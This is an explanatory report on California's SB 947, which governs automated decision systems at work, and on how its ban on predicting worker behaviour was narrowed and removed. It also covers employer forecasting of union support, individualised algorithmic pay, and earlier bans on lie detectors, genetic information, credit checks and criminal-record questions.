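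Business groups that opposed both SB 7 and SB 947 said an Assembly committee had removed the complete ban on predicting behaviour from SB 7 before the veto. The veto was therefore not a judgement on banning predictions. In early 2026, the groups complained that SB 947 had brought the ban back.

### How SB 947 shrank

McNerney introduced SB 947 on 2 February 2026. Its ban on "predictive behavior analysis" covered any system that predicted, inferred or modified a worker's behaviour, beliefs, intentions, personality, emotional state or other characteristics, regardless of how the employer used the result. Read literally, it would have forbidden a personality test for choosing team leaders.

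Legislators narrowed the ban in SB 947 in stages before deleting it. On 14 May, days before the Senate passed the bill, senators deleted inferences, personality and emotional state from the definition. They also limited the ban to cases where the employer intended to use the analysis for an employment-related decision. On 16 June, in the Assembly, McNerney removed systems that modify behaviour, along with separate rules on customer ratings and on pay. On 21 August the Assembly deleted what was left of the ban.

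| Subject | February 2026 | Mid-June 2026 | Signed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a system to break other laws | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Inferring protected status, such as race or disability | Banned | Banned | Banned, for employees |
| Predicting behaviour, beliefs or intentions | Banned for any purpose | Banned if meant for an employment-related decision | No ban |
| Inferring personality or emotional state | Banned for any purpose | No ban | No ban |
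| Exercise of legal rights | "Identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action" | "Predict or take adverse action" | "Predict and take adverse action" |
| Customer ratings as the only or main input | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Setting pay from data about the individual | Banned, with exceptions | No ban | No ban |
| Independent contractors | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

A Senate floor analysis of SB 947, dated 30 August, lists the deletion of the ban on predictive behaviour analysis among the Assembly's changes. A few paragraphs later, it quotes Sen. Jerry McNerney saying that the bill prohibits such analysis, which had been true in the spring. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), released by McNerney's office the next day, describes the final bill as a law about human oversight of firing and discipline and does not mention prediction.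 Anyone relying on a summary of SB 947 should check which version of the bill it describes.

The surviving prohibitions are in section 1522(a) of the Labor Code, which has three parts. An employer may not use an automated decision system to break labour, safety, employment or civil rights law, or to prevent compliance with it. This bans little that was legal before, but it gives the state another way to enforce existing rules.

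The employer also may not use such a system to infer an employee's protected status, which includes race, religion, disability, medical condition, sex, age and sexual orientation. This bans the inference itself, even if the employer takes no action against the employee. The ban applies better to present facts than to forecasts. It clearly covers software that infers that an employee is pregnant, but it may not cover software that estimates an employee's chance of becoming pregnant next year, because she does not yet have the protected status. Employers that don't record race sometimes estimate it from names and addresses to check a tool for bias, and the ban has no exception for such testing. They could argue that a program used only for these checks is not an automated decision system, since it does not assist a decision about anyone.

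The remaining part of section 1522(a) concerns legal rights, and its effect depends on one word.

### What the word "and" permits

Under the signed text of SB 947, an employer may not use an automated decision system to "predict and take adverse action against a worker for exercising their legal rights". Until July, the bill read "predict or take". The Assembly Judiciary Committee proposed "and" on 30 June as a technical change to make clear that the bill forbids predicting and then acting on the prediction.

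A prediction alone would probably have been illegal if the law had used "or", but because it uses "and", an employer seems free to predict which employees will assert their rights, as long as it takes no adverse action against them. A warehouse company could rank its sites by how likely staff are to report safety violations, then send its lawyers to the sites at the top of the list. The staff there might well find this intimidating, but no individual would have suffered an adverse action in the ordinary sense, and the law does not define the term. Under the same reading, an employer could forecast union support and plan a campaign against it.

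The change to "and" would have mattered less when the Judiciary Committee proposed it, because the bill still contained the wider ban on predicting behaviour for employment-related decisions. Any employer that forecast safety complaints in order to reassign people would have broken that ban. The Assembly deleted it seven weeks later, leaving the clause on legal rights as the only one that could cover such forecasts.

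The phrase "for exercising" causes another problem. Suppose software predicts that an employee will claim unpaid overtime, and the employer cuts her hours before she does. The employer could argue that it did not punish her "for exercising" a right, because she had not yet exercised one. A court would probably reject this argument, because it would make the word "predict" almost pointless and contradicts the committee's explanation. But the legislature could have avoided the problem by writing "for exercising or being likely to exercise".

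The opposite case, in which an employer punishes someone for a claim she has already made and no prediction is involved, is less troubling. The clause may not apply, because its "and" could be read to require a prediction as well. But such retaliation is usually illegal under other laws, and the ban on using a system to break those laws would then cover it.

The law's text covered both employees and independent contractors until August, when contractors were removed. Business groups had argued that a contractor's relationship with a company is more like one between two businesses. Uber and Lyft added that Proposition 22, a measure approved by California's voters, already governs how they remove drivers from their apps. The final text protects employees, which should still include any contractor whom a court finds to be an employee.

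The change excludes many of the people whose treatment supporters cited in arguing for the bill. The Senate Labor Committee's analysis quotes the unions on nurses who get shifts and pay rates from the ShiftKey app, and on Amazon Flex drivers, independent contractors who can lose their work automatically after late deliveries. By contrast, the EU's Platform Work Directive protects self-employed people from predictions about whether they will exercise their fundamental rights.

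The August edit replaced "worker" with "employee" nearly everywhere, but it left "a worker" in the clause on legal rights and removed the definition of "worker". A contractor could argue that this clause still protects him, but the floor analysis would count heavily against him because it records that the legislature struck contractors from the bill.

Job applicants have little protection under any version. The June text listed hiring as an employment-related decision, but its definition of "worker" did not mention applicants. In the signed law, the ban on inferring protected status covers only employees. An applicant would have to rely mainly on the rule against using a system to break other laws, including discrimination law.

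### The argument over a broad ban

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, argued that a ban on predictions would protect people from being "profiled and disciplined based on actions they have not committed". Its main example was Teramind, whose software, according to the federation, can examine an employee's debts and spending habits to flag her as likely to commit fraud. The employee may never have stolen anything, but she can't disprove a forecast, and if her employer simply trusts her less, she may never learn why.

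McNerney also argued that predictions about behaviour often discriminate, citing a 2024 survey in which 63% of Black workers and 52% of Latino workers reported automated management, compared with 35% of white workers. These figures measure exposure to automated management, which mostly means task allocation, rather than whether predictions treat Black and Latino workers worse. If predictions do treat them worse, discrimination law already applies.

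The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies replied that a complete ban would outlaw useful tools. Banks, for example, use software to assess the risk of fraud, and the same software can catch dishonest employees. They also argued that the bill would discourage tools that reduce bias. Evidence from hiring gives this some support, since managers who overruled a test often made worse hires, but the bill hardly covered job applicants.

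On fraud, both sides were describing similar software. A bank can use it to detect something a teller did, such as moving money out of a customer's account, or to predict something she might do, for example by marking her as a risk because she has debts. The February version of the bill would have banned the prediction and, because it also covered inferences about behaviour, perhaps the detection too, so the business groups had a point. By June the bill covered only predictions meant for employment-related decisions. The bank could have kept its transaction monitoring, but not a score used to move indebted tellers away from the cash desk. A ban on using employees' debts and spending as inputs would have addressed the unions' example more directly and left the bank's fraud controls alone.

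The June text's list of employment-related decisions included pay, schedules, tasks, training, promotion, and health and safety, which cover most of the reasons an employer would want to predict an individual's behaviour. The Judiciary Committee defended the text as moderate because employers could still use automated systems for most decisions. That is true of systems that rank or direct workers, but it is less convincing for forecasts.

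### Three tools under five texts

The table applies each text to the same three tools to show how they differ. The retailer uses its quitting score to choose who gets training. The stress detector analyses call-centre agents' voices and alerts their managers. The safety-risk score uses shift patterns, speeding and past incidents to predict which delivery drivers will have an accident, so that the company can rest or retrain them. In the table, "not banned" means only that the text in question does not forbid the tool. Other laws, and other parts of the same law, may still restrict it.

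| Text | Quitting score | Stress detector | Safety-risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Not banned | Banned | Not banned |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 7 (platforms only) | Probably not banned | Banned | Not banned, unless it infers health or uses off-duty data |
| SB 947, February 2026 | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| SB 947, mid-June 2026 | Banned | Probably not banned | Probably banned |
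| SB 947 as signed | Not banned | Not banned, unless it infers a disability or medical condition | Not banned, unless it penalises the use of legal rights |

The June version of SB 947 has the strangest results. The call centre could probably have kept its stress detector, because senators had removed emotional state from the definition and the detector estimates how an agent feels now, not what she will do. But the company would have broken the law by using the safety-risk score to protect a driver by resting her. The score does predict behaviour, at least where accidents result from how people drive, and the decision to rest her affects both her schedule and her safety. A safety exception like the one in the AI Act could avoid this, but no version of SB 947 had one.

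The signed law leaves California far more permissive than the EU towards the stress detector. SB 947 does not forbid decisions by automated systems that draw on emotion recognition, although Adams-Prassl writes that Californian employment law already does. The state's civil rights regulations, as the Assembly Judiciary Committee summarises them, mention software that evaluates facial expressions and voices, but they forbid only using it to discriminate. A Californian call centre can therefore probably measure its agents' stress, as long as the software does not also infer an anxiety disorder or another protected condition.

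Almost none of these bans cover the quitting score. A courier's lawyer could argue that resigning exercises the Charter right to choose an occupation, which would bring a platform's quitting score under Article 7, but that stretches a rule written mainly with collective rights in mind. In California, the retailer may use the score to exclude cashiers from training, but before dismissing someone mainly because of her score, it would need a person to corroborate the decision. The retailer should still check what drives the score. If a cashier's score is high because she took legally protected leave, denying her training could be illegal retaliation, and using the score to do it would then also violate section 1522(a).

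The same applies to the drivers. It is sensible to include past incidents in a safety-risk score, but the company may know about some of them only because drivers reported their own injuries. A score that flags people who report injuries may predict the next compensation claim instead of the next crash. If the company then takes those drivers off the road without pay, it has made a prediction and taken adverse action, so even the narrow clause that California kept would probably apply.

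## Should employers be barred from predicting union support or the lowest pay a worker will accept?

An accurate forecast of union support is more dangerous to workers than a faulty one, because the employer can start working against the union before the staff have organised. Accuracy also makes pay predictions more dangerous, because a company that knows the lowest wage a courier would accept can pay her no more than that, while an overestimate would leave her better paid. In both cases the employer learns something that workers would normally keep to themselves while they bargain.

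### Who has actually scored workers for union support

The best-documented case is Whole Foods, Amazon's supermarket chain. Computer Weekly's *Amazon's Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts* reports that Business Insider obtained documents about an interactive map that rated each of the chain's 510 stores, and spoke to at least five people who knew about it. The score combined more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, "loyalty", racial diversity, calls to a human resources tip line, safety violations and distance from a union office. In a statement quoted in Inverse's *Whole Foods is tracking which stores are most likely to unionize*, the company said the map was "designed to identify stores at risk of unionization" so that it could direct resources to them, but did not specify what those resources were.

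It is unclear whether the map worked. Business Insider's report came out in 2020, and Hadero and Baumann (2025), in *Whole Foods Market in Philadelphia becomes the first to unionize*, reported the chain's first successful union vote in January 2025. The map may have helped the company prevent earlier campaigns, or there may have been few to prevent.

The evidence on Perceptyx's Union Vulnerability Index, mentioned earlier, is weaker, and descriptions of the index conflict. The California committee described an index that flags groups and locations. But HR Brew's *How companies use predictive analytics to get ahead of union drives* (2021) reported that vendors like Perceptyx create a score for each employee. *Who's Got the Power?*, a July 2026 white paper by Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji for two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and the National Institute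 for Workers' Rights, makes the same claim. The white paper relies on a 2020 press report and a 2019 post on Perceptyx's own blog, and the product may have changed since then. All of these accounts describe the software's capabilities and don't show how any customer used it.

At least one consultancy has scored individual workers, though. Frerick and colleagues cite a 2021 VICE investigation of IRI Consultants, a firm that helps employers resist unions. IRI collected details of hospital employees' finances, health, family background and temperament, and from these scored how likely each person was to organise or vote for a union. Another consultant, Matt Antonek, told HR Brew that he had made heat maps of stores.

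Frerick and colleagues list 28 cases of what they call "algorithmic unionbusting". Most involve monitoring, such as reading staff messages or tracking social media posts, and some are only allegations. Seven entries come from a single news report about one tool that gauges the mood of employees' messages. Only the Whole Foods and IRI entries clearly describe an employer or consultant estimating who would support a union. The list is good evidence that employers monitor organisers, but it does little to show that many of them try to predict organising.

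Antonek gives the best defence of his maps. He says a bad score is a sign that a store is "unhealthy" and that managers should find out what is worrying the staff. If managers then fix the rota, the workers are better off. But the workers may also lose the chance to win something more lasting, since a manager who grants a better rota to avoid a union can withdraw it once the risk has passed.

### What American labour law forbids

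The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or conditions, whether or not a union is involved. It excludes independent contractors, supervisors, and farm and domestic workers. Employers may not interfere with, restrain or coerce employees who use these rights. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, has found violations where managers watched workers through binoculars, photographed them because of union activity, or started sitting with them at breaks during a campaign. Employers also break the law if they make workers think someone is spying on them, even when nobody is.

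The Board objects to surveillance that is out of the ordinary. An employer may generally continue a practice adopted before anyone began to organise, so employers have a reason to collect as much data as possible early on. A store map built from turnover figures and old staff surveys requires no new surveillance.

Retaliation is illegal too, but the worker has to show that she took part in protected activity, that the employer knew about it, and that the employer acted partly out of hostility to it. The employer can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. As with California's new law, it is unclear whether the ban on retaliation protects a cashier whose employer cuts her hours because software predicts that she will organise. Even if it does, she would have to prove that the prediction existed and that it influenced her manager, and no federal law requires the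 employer to tell her about it.

Cases where the employer punishes nobody are harder. During a union campaign, managers may not threaten workers, interrogate them, spy on them or promise them benefits for staying out of the union. According to HR Brew, companies use forecasts before any sign of organising so they can respond without breaking these rules. A pay rise in the week before a vote would look like a bribe, but a year earlier it looks like ordinary management. John Logan, a labour scholar at San Francisco State University, told HR Brew that such monitoring is far less likely to lead to a complaint because workers don't know about it.

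A 1959 law requires employers and consultants to file public reports when the consultants are hired to persuade workers about organising. But it exempts consultants who only give advice and never deal with the workers directly. The Department of Labor estimated in 2016 that closing this gap would raise the number of consultants' reports from 387 to 4,194.

In October 2022 the Board's general counsel, Jennifer Abruzzo, issued a memo urging the Board to take a stricter approach and presume that electronic monitoring and algorithmic management are illegal where they interfere with workers' right to organise. The employer would then have to show a legitimate need that it could not meet in a less intrusive way. Even if it did, it would normally have to disclose which technologies it used, why, and what it did with the data. This disclosure would have mattered most for predictions that employers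 make without workers' knowledge. The memo only set out what the counsel wanted the Board to decide, so it never bound employers, and the counsel's office withdrew it in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. Credit-reporting law may give some workers another way to see a score that an outside firm has sold to their employer.

Disclosure alone would not stop Whole Foods from using its map, since the company openly defended it. A ban on making the forecast, like the one that protects Europe's platform workers, would go further, but employers could easily relabel it. Antonek's "unhealthy" stores are probably much the same as those likely to unionise. Frerick and colleagues would therefore also forbid employers to collect or use data to oppose a union.

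### Unions make predictions too

Unionen, a Swedish union with nearly 650,000 white-collar members, gets more than 900 calls a day from members about problems at work. According to VICE's *How a labor union is using an algorithm*, Unionen researcher Fredrik Söderqvist was developing software to combine records of those calls with data on companies' past behaviour. He hoped to forecast which companies were likely to cut jobs or pay. The software would also flag companies that looked set to make good profits and hire as places for the union to start organising. The article is several years old, and at the time Söderqvist still had to make sure that his data gathering complied with EU rules.

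If Unionen may choose its targets this way, it seems unfair to forbid Whole Foods to do the same. Banning each side from forecasting what the other will do would be a bad way to treat them equally. Unionen could no longer warn its members about layoffs, and a hospital could not estimate the chance of a strike to arrange cover for its patients.

The two forecasts also differ in ways that justify different treatment. Unionen predicted what firms would do with jobs and pay, while Whole Foods used its map to estimate whether workers would use a right that the law protects from their employer's interference. A union that picks a promising company still has to persuade its workers, whereas an employer with a map already controls their hours, pay and promotion.

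Frerick and colleagues make a related argument that privacy exists partly to protect people from those with power over them. They use it to defend the PRO Act, a federal bill that would make employers give unions a list of eligible voters once the Board has approved an election. Opponents say this violates employees' privacy. The argument about power is a good answer to an employer who objects, but a weaker one to a cashier who doesn't want the union to have her details.

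A worker would have an even stronger objection if the union bought data about her debts and used it to estimate how she would vote. A rule could bar both employers and unions from using purchased personal data to predict how named workers will vote, while still letting organisers judge support from conversations. But for forecasts about a whole store, it makes sense to restrict only the employer.

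### How software could find the lowest acceptable wage

Economists call the lowest pay at which someone will take a job her reservation wage. Employers have long tried to guess it, for instance by asking applicants what they earn now. Platforms such as Uber can estimate it more accurately because each worker accepts or rejects offers many times a day, and each decision is evidence of what pay she will accept.

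A hypothetical delivery company receives $15 per trip and has three couriers. Its software uses their past answers to estimate how likely each is to accept an offer of $9, $11 or $13. The company's expected profit on an offer is the chance of acceptance multiplied by the difference between $15 and the offer. One courier, Ana, has an estimated 80% chance of accepting $9, so the expected profit on that offer is 0.80 × $6, or $4.80.

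| Offer | Ana accepts | Ben accepts | Cy accepts | Expected profit if all three get this offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 80% | 10% | 0% | $5.40 |
| $11 | 90% | 70% | 10% | $6.80 |
| $13 | 95% | 90% | 80% | $5.30 |

If the company has to make everyone the same offer, its most profitable choice is $11. If it can set pay individually, its most profitable choice is to offer Ana $9, Ben $11 and Cy $13, which raises its expected profit to $9.20. Ana then gets $2 less per trip for the same work because she rarely says no. She may be saving for a holiday or be behind on her rent, but the software can work without data on her reasons. If it wrongly predicted that she would respond to offers as Cy does, the company would offer her $13.

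But Cy and customers gain. Each time the company made all three couriers an offer, they would together accept an average of 1.7 trips if everyone were offered $11, and 2.3 with individual offers. The increase comes mostly from Cy, who now finds the work worth doing.

### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

Veena Dubal, a law professor in California, named the practice in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023). Drawing on research among Uber drivers in the San Francisco area, she argued that paying people differently for the same work based on their personal data conflicts with the spirit of equal-pay laws and leaves workers unable to predict their earnings. She proposed a restriction on such pay that workers could not sign away. By her account, summarised in Fordham Law News, it is legal in the United States unless it violates minimum-wage or discrimination laws.

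Her evidence showed how drivers experienced the system but could not establish how Uber set their pay. Two brothers who sat in the same room with their Uber apps open saw different pay for nearly identical jobs, but their test could not establish how Uber set pay either. WFDD (2023) reported that the brothers could only guess why the pay differed.

Kala (2025), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, has since tested the idea on about 1.9 million trips by 647 American Uber drivers, who had given their data to a research group. In 2022 Uber replaced its fixed rates per mile and per minute with pay set by an algorithm. The change came at different times in different places, and some states kept the old rates, so Kala could compare drivers under the two systems. The algorithm reduced base pay by about $1 a trip, or 6.3%, after allowing for differences between trips and drivers. Pay also became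 more unequal, and it fell most for drivers who rejected few offers, as would happen if the algorithm were learning who would work for less.

However, the part of the cut that depended on the individual driver was small. A driver who made 130 trips a month, the average in the sample, lost about $130. A typical driver who was ten percentage points less likely to reject an offer lost only another $14. The pattern could also have arisen even if Uber treated all drivers alike. If the new system simply made offers more varied, drivers who rejected the bad ones would end up with better-paid trips. Kala's data include completed trips but not rejected offers, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

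Kala also found benefits, with fares falling by $2.88 a trip and drivers' waits between trips by 1.68 minutes. The average trip in the sample took 16 minutes, paid about $16 and followed a wait of 17 minutes. By a rough calculation from these averages, the lower pay and shorter waits together would have reduced a driver's gross earnings only slightly, from about $28.90 an hour to $28.60. But drivers would have covered more miles in that hour, and they pay for their own fuel. Kala concludes that a blanket ban could make the market less efficient and prefers other remedies, such as taxing platforms' profits and sharing the money among workers.

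Kala's theoretical model also suggests that drivers can resist. If Ana turns down some $9 offers she would gladly have taken, the software may classify her as more like Ben and offer her $11. She loses income in the meantime, so this tactic is least practical for the people the system hurts most.

Workers may not resist a pay cut that seems impersonal. In an experiment with 382 workers, *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) found that an AI manager gave lower ratings than human managers and cut wages by 40%, but did not reduce workers' motivation or sense of fairness. The AI judged their work but did not estimate what pay they would accept. Still, the result suggests that an employer can't rely on complaints to find out that software is underpaying people.

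### Has it spread beyond the apps?

Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* reviews 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers. It judges 20 of them highly likely to enable what it calls surveillance pay, mostly in areas such as customer service and health care. Of those 20, 16 linked their products to payroll or personnel systems. But the review examined products and did not observe anyone's wages. It names large customers, including Intuit and Colgate-Palmolive, but does not show that these companies set pay individually.

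Many of the products also base pay on ratings or productivity, which differs from estimating the least a person would accept. A call-centre agent who loses a bonus because software misjudged her calls has a real complaint, but better measurement could fix the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* adds that algorithmic pay outside app work is rarely a separate tool and tends to consist of settings in ordinary payroll and timekeeping software, such as automatic deductions and bonus thresholds. These settings can also cost workers money, but they don't require any prediction about the worker.

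### The bills and the employers' case

Colorado's legislature passed House Bill 26-1210 in May 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026), the bill barred companies from making an algorithm's analysis of "surveillance data" a substantial factor in an individual's wage. Such data is gathered by observing people or drawing inferences about them, and relates to their personal characteristics, online behaviour or biometrics. A company could still vary pay by seniority or by the tasks a worker had to perform, if it told workers which data it used and how. Workers could also have asked for their data and challenged errors.

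Governor Jared Polis vetoed the bill on 2 June, although the legislature's summary still calls it an act. He objected that it covered any technology that "incidentally influences a price or wage amount", according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado bill to ban surveillance prices, wages vetoed by Gov. Polis* (2026), but his examples were about shoppers who would lose discounts. EPIC replied in *Colorado Governor Vetoes Surveillance Pricing Bill* (2026) that the bill had carefully drawn exemptions for such discounts. The veto is weak evidence of what Polis would do with a bill that covered only wages.

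Other states have similar proposals. New York's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) went to the Senate's labour committee in February. Illinois's *Surveillance-Based Wages* (2026) would forbid employers to use surveillance data in an automated system that informs an employee's individual wage, and would let workers sue. The House sent it back to its Rules Committee on 27 March. California's SB 947 originally included a ban on individualised pay, which was removed in June. Maryland passed a law this year, but it covers grocery prices, not wages.

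The US Chamber of Commerce had asked Polis to veto the bill. Its letter, *Veto of HB 26-1210 from Governor Polis* (Richards, 2026), argued that the bill would cover common compensation tools and that letting individuals sue would encourage abusive litigation. The letter gives no example of such a tool, but plausible ones include commission, which rewards salespeople for selling more, and extra pay on a rainy Friday, which brings out couriers when customers need them. Employers also say, reasonably, that people doing the same job have never all earned the same, since some negotiate better than others.

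Colorado's bill would have allowed most of this. Kilgarriff (2026), in *Colorado HB26-1210*, a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that the bill did not prohibit wage variation as such. Extra pay on a rainy Friday depends on the weather, and a simple count of sales is probably not surveillance data. But the exception for seniority and tasks did not mention performance, so a bonus based on how an agent used her computer might have been illegal even if it rewarded good work. The Chamber's objection was reasonable on this point, and a legislature could meet it by adding an exception for measured results. The argument from negotiation is weaker, because an applicant can hide in an interview how badly she needs the job, but Ana can't hide that from software that has recorded every offer she took.

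A narrower rule would let a company vary pay with the trip, the hour or the results, as long as any worker who did the same thing got the same pay. Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability* raises the question of whether a ban should similarly allow bonuses that a company offers consistently to everyone. It also warns that classing drivers as employees would give them a wage floor but would not stop companies from personalising pay above it. Under the narrower rule, the delivery company would have to go back to offering all three couriers $11, so Ana would get her $2 back and Cy would again turn down most of the work.

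## What happened when earlier laws banned predictors such as lie detectors and credit checks?

American law has barred most private employers from using lie detectors since 1988 and genetic information since 2009, and eleven states now restrict credit checks. Employers can use all three to predict how a worker will behave or how healthy she will stay, so these laws are the closest precedents for banning a prediction at work. But an employer that loses one source of information can still guess. When many states and cities made employers wait before asking about criminal records, some employers appear to have used applicants' race to guess who had one.

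### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act forbids employers to require, request or suggest a lie detector test, to use the results of one, or to punish anyone who refuses. The Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008) defines a lie detector as a device, such as a polygraph or a voice stress analyser, used to give an opinion on a person's honesty. Workers and applicants can sue within three years for a job, a promotion or lost pay.

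Supporters of the act argued mainly that the tests were inaccurate. In 1983 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment had found very little evidence that polygraphs worked for screening staff or applicants. Supporters also considered the questioning intrusive.

The exceptions only partly fit that argument. An employer may give a polygraph test to an employee if it reasonably suspects her of involvement in a theft or similar loss, she had access to the property, and it first tells her why it suspects her. This is defensible even if the polygraph is mediocre, because guilt is more common among a few suspects than among all job applicants. But certain security firms and drug companies may also test applicants, and government employers are exempt altogether. A polygraph that is too inaccurate to screen cashiers is also too inaccurate to screen guards, so those exemptions make sense only if lawmakers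 thought a weak test was better than none where a bad hire could do serious harm.

The act covers devices, so a written questionnaire about attitudes to theft falls outside it, and interest in such questionnaires grew after the ban. Software that rates honesty from a voice or a face is much closer to the act's definition. The federal act leaves stricter state laws in place, according to a Department of Labor guide. Massachusetts has its own ban, and an applicant there sued the pharmacy chain CVS, alleging that software had scored his video interview for integrity. In 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, *Baker v. CVS Health*.

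### Genetic information

The employment title of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 applies to employers with at least 15 workers. It bars them from using genetic information in any employment decision and, with a few exceptions, from requesting or buying it. Genetic information includes family medical history as well as test results. An employer doesn't break the law if a manager overhears that a colleague's father has cancer, or if it receives such information through a voluntary health programme or family leave paperwork. It still can't use the information in employment decisions.

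The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers from using genetic information even when it predicts illness accurately. A man whose mother has Huntington's disease has a 50% chance of inheriting it, and a test can tell him almost for certain whether he has. An employer may not act on either fact. One reason is that he can't change his genes. Congress also gave a practical reason, which was that people who feared discrimination might avoid tests and treatments that could help them. That reason becomes stronger as the tests improve.

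But the act's coverage depends on where the information comes from. It probably wouldn't cover software that estimated the same man's future health from his pharmacy purchases, because the software would use neither a genetic test nor his family history. Disability law might cover it.

### Credit reports

Washington passed the first state limit on credit checks in 2007. Industry surveys cited in *No More Credit Score*, a 2016 study by Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag, found that 47% of employers used credit information to screen applicants. New York became the eleventh state with such a limit when its law took effect on 18 April 2026, according to Fuchs's *New York Is the Eleventh State to Restrict Employers' Use of Credit*. The New York State Senate's *S3072* (2025) lists versions of the bill introduced in every session since 2015.

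The case for these laws rests on both fairness and accuracy. Supporters of New York's ban argued that credit checks fuel discrimination against poor people and people of colour, according to the New York State Senate's *Senator Sanders' Credit History Ban Bill Clears Senate and Assembly*. Clifford and Shoag cite earlier research that found no correlation between credit scores and job performance.

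But the exemptions assume that credit history helps predict theft, since otherwise there would be no reason to check a finance director's credit. When the governor signed New York's law, its exemptions included senior financial positions and jobs with regular access to trade secrets (Lewandoski 2026, *New York*). A later amendment widened one exemption and added public employers, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8789*. Other states typically exempt jobs in which workers could easily embezzle, commit fraud or steal from customers, according to *Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*. Fairness is the better justification for the general ban, because a hospital bill can ruin someone's credit, and being refused work makes the debt harder to repay.

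According to the law firm Proskauer, New York's law also bars agencies that compile background reports from including credit history in reports for employment purposes, unless the job is exempt. This rule is easier to enforce than one that binds only employers, because there are far fewer agencies than employers to monitor.

### Guessing from the group

In economics, statistical discrimination means judging a person by the average of a group for lack of information about that person. Suppose a shop manager has applications from 100 Black and 100 white young men without college degrees. Thirty of the Black men and 25 of the white men have criminal convictions, and he doesn't want to hire anyone with a conviction. If the form asks about convictions, he rejects those 55 and can treat the other 145 alike.

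If the form doesn't ask about convictions, the employer sees only names and work histories. To avoid interviewing people he will later reject, he calls the white applicants first. This hurts the 70 Black men with clean records and helps the 25 white men with convictions. It is illegal race discrimination even though he is right about the averages, and the difference he is reacting to is only five men in a hundred.

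"Ban the box" laws put managers in roughly this position. They remove the question about criminal convictions, usually a tick box, from the first application form. Most let the employer run a background check later, so they delay access to the information instead of banning it. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) reports that 37 states and 150 cities and counties had some version by 2021, although most covered only public employers.

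### Fifteen thousand invented applicants

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested how private employers responded to laws that removed questions about criminal records from job applications. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after the laws there took effect in 2015. They gave each man a distinctively Black or white name and varied whether he had a felony conviction. Where the form asked about records, applicants without one were 63% more likely to get a callback. At the companies that had to remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the change and 43% more after it.

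*Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr 2016), an earlier draft, breaks down the callbacks at those companies. The table's last column subtracts the 1.3-point rise in callbacks at companies where nothing had changed.

| Applicant | Callbacks before | Callbacks after | Adjusted change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, with a record | 8.8% | 15.0% | +4.9 |
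| White, no record | 13.8% | 15.0% | −0.1 |
| Black, with a record | 8.4% | 11.0% | +1.3 |
| Black, no record | 12.7% | 11.0% | −3.0 |

Black men with records gained a little, so the law partly did what it was meant to do. But white men with records gained nearly four times as much, and Black men without records lost the most. Employers seem to have assumed that white applicants had clean records and that many Black applicants did not.

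The design is strong because the researchers wrote the applications themselves and gave applicants of both races equivalent qualifications. The racial gap did not grow at companies that had never asked about records, which is probably what would have happened at the other companies without the ban. But the estimated effect was only just statistically significant in most versions of the analysis, and the experiment measured callbacks rather than hiring. Half the invented applicants had convictions, a far higher share than among most real applicants, and all had racially distinctive names, while only about half of real applicants do.

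Agan and Starr suggest that employers could hide names as well as criminal records. An essay on the labour-law blog OnLabor argues that the result doesn't justify bringing back the question about records, because that would let employers "take hostages" by threatening to discriminate by race if they can't discriminate by record. The essay favours banning the question and enforcing the law against racial discrimination. It acknowledges the objection that such laws are poorly enforced, particularly for subjective decisions like whom to call back.

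### Did fewer Black men find work?

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to compare employment in places before and after they adopted such laws, with data from 2004 to 2014. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without college degrees, the laws reduced the share in work by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1%. For similar Hispanic men the share fell by 2.3 points, though this result is less certain. Older Black men without degrees, who are less likely to have been in prison recently, became more likely to have jobs. That suggests employers were avoiding likely ex-prisoners and did not simply dislike Black workers.

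Later researchers have found this result hard to reproduce. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of laws and still found a similar fall in the Current Population Survey. But they found no detectable effect in the American Community Survey, another government survey whose much larger sample should have made an effect of that size easier to detect.

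Kaestner and Wang extended the period to 2019. For 2004 to 2014 they found a fall in employment of three to four points among young Black men, close to Doleac and Hansen's result. From 2014 to 2019 they found a rise of two points, and over the whole period no statistically significant effect. A tighter labour market could explain the change, since employers who are short of staff are less able to avoid hiring from a whole group. Doleac and Hansen also estimated larger effects when unemployment was high. But Kaestner and Wang found that the early fall came from laws covering only state government jobs. Those are a small share of all jobs, so it is hard to see how the laws could have put so many young Black men out of work.

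The people these laws were meant to help don't seem to have gained much either. *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?* (Rose 2021) linked earnings and court records for roughly 300,000 people with convictions in Washington State, and found that Seattle's 2013 law had a negligible effect on their employment and earnings. The law covered private employers and required a legitimate business reason for rejecting someone because of a record. Rose suggests that employers may have rejected people at a later stage, or that people with records may already have been applying to employers that didn't mind. A Massachusetts study that Rose summarises found that employment among people with records fell by 2.4 percentage points, and attributed the fall to people holding out for better jobs.

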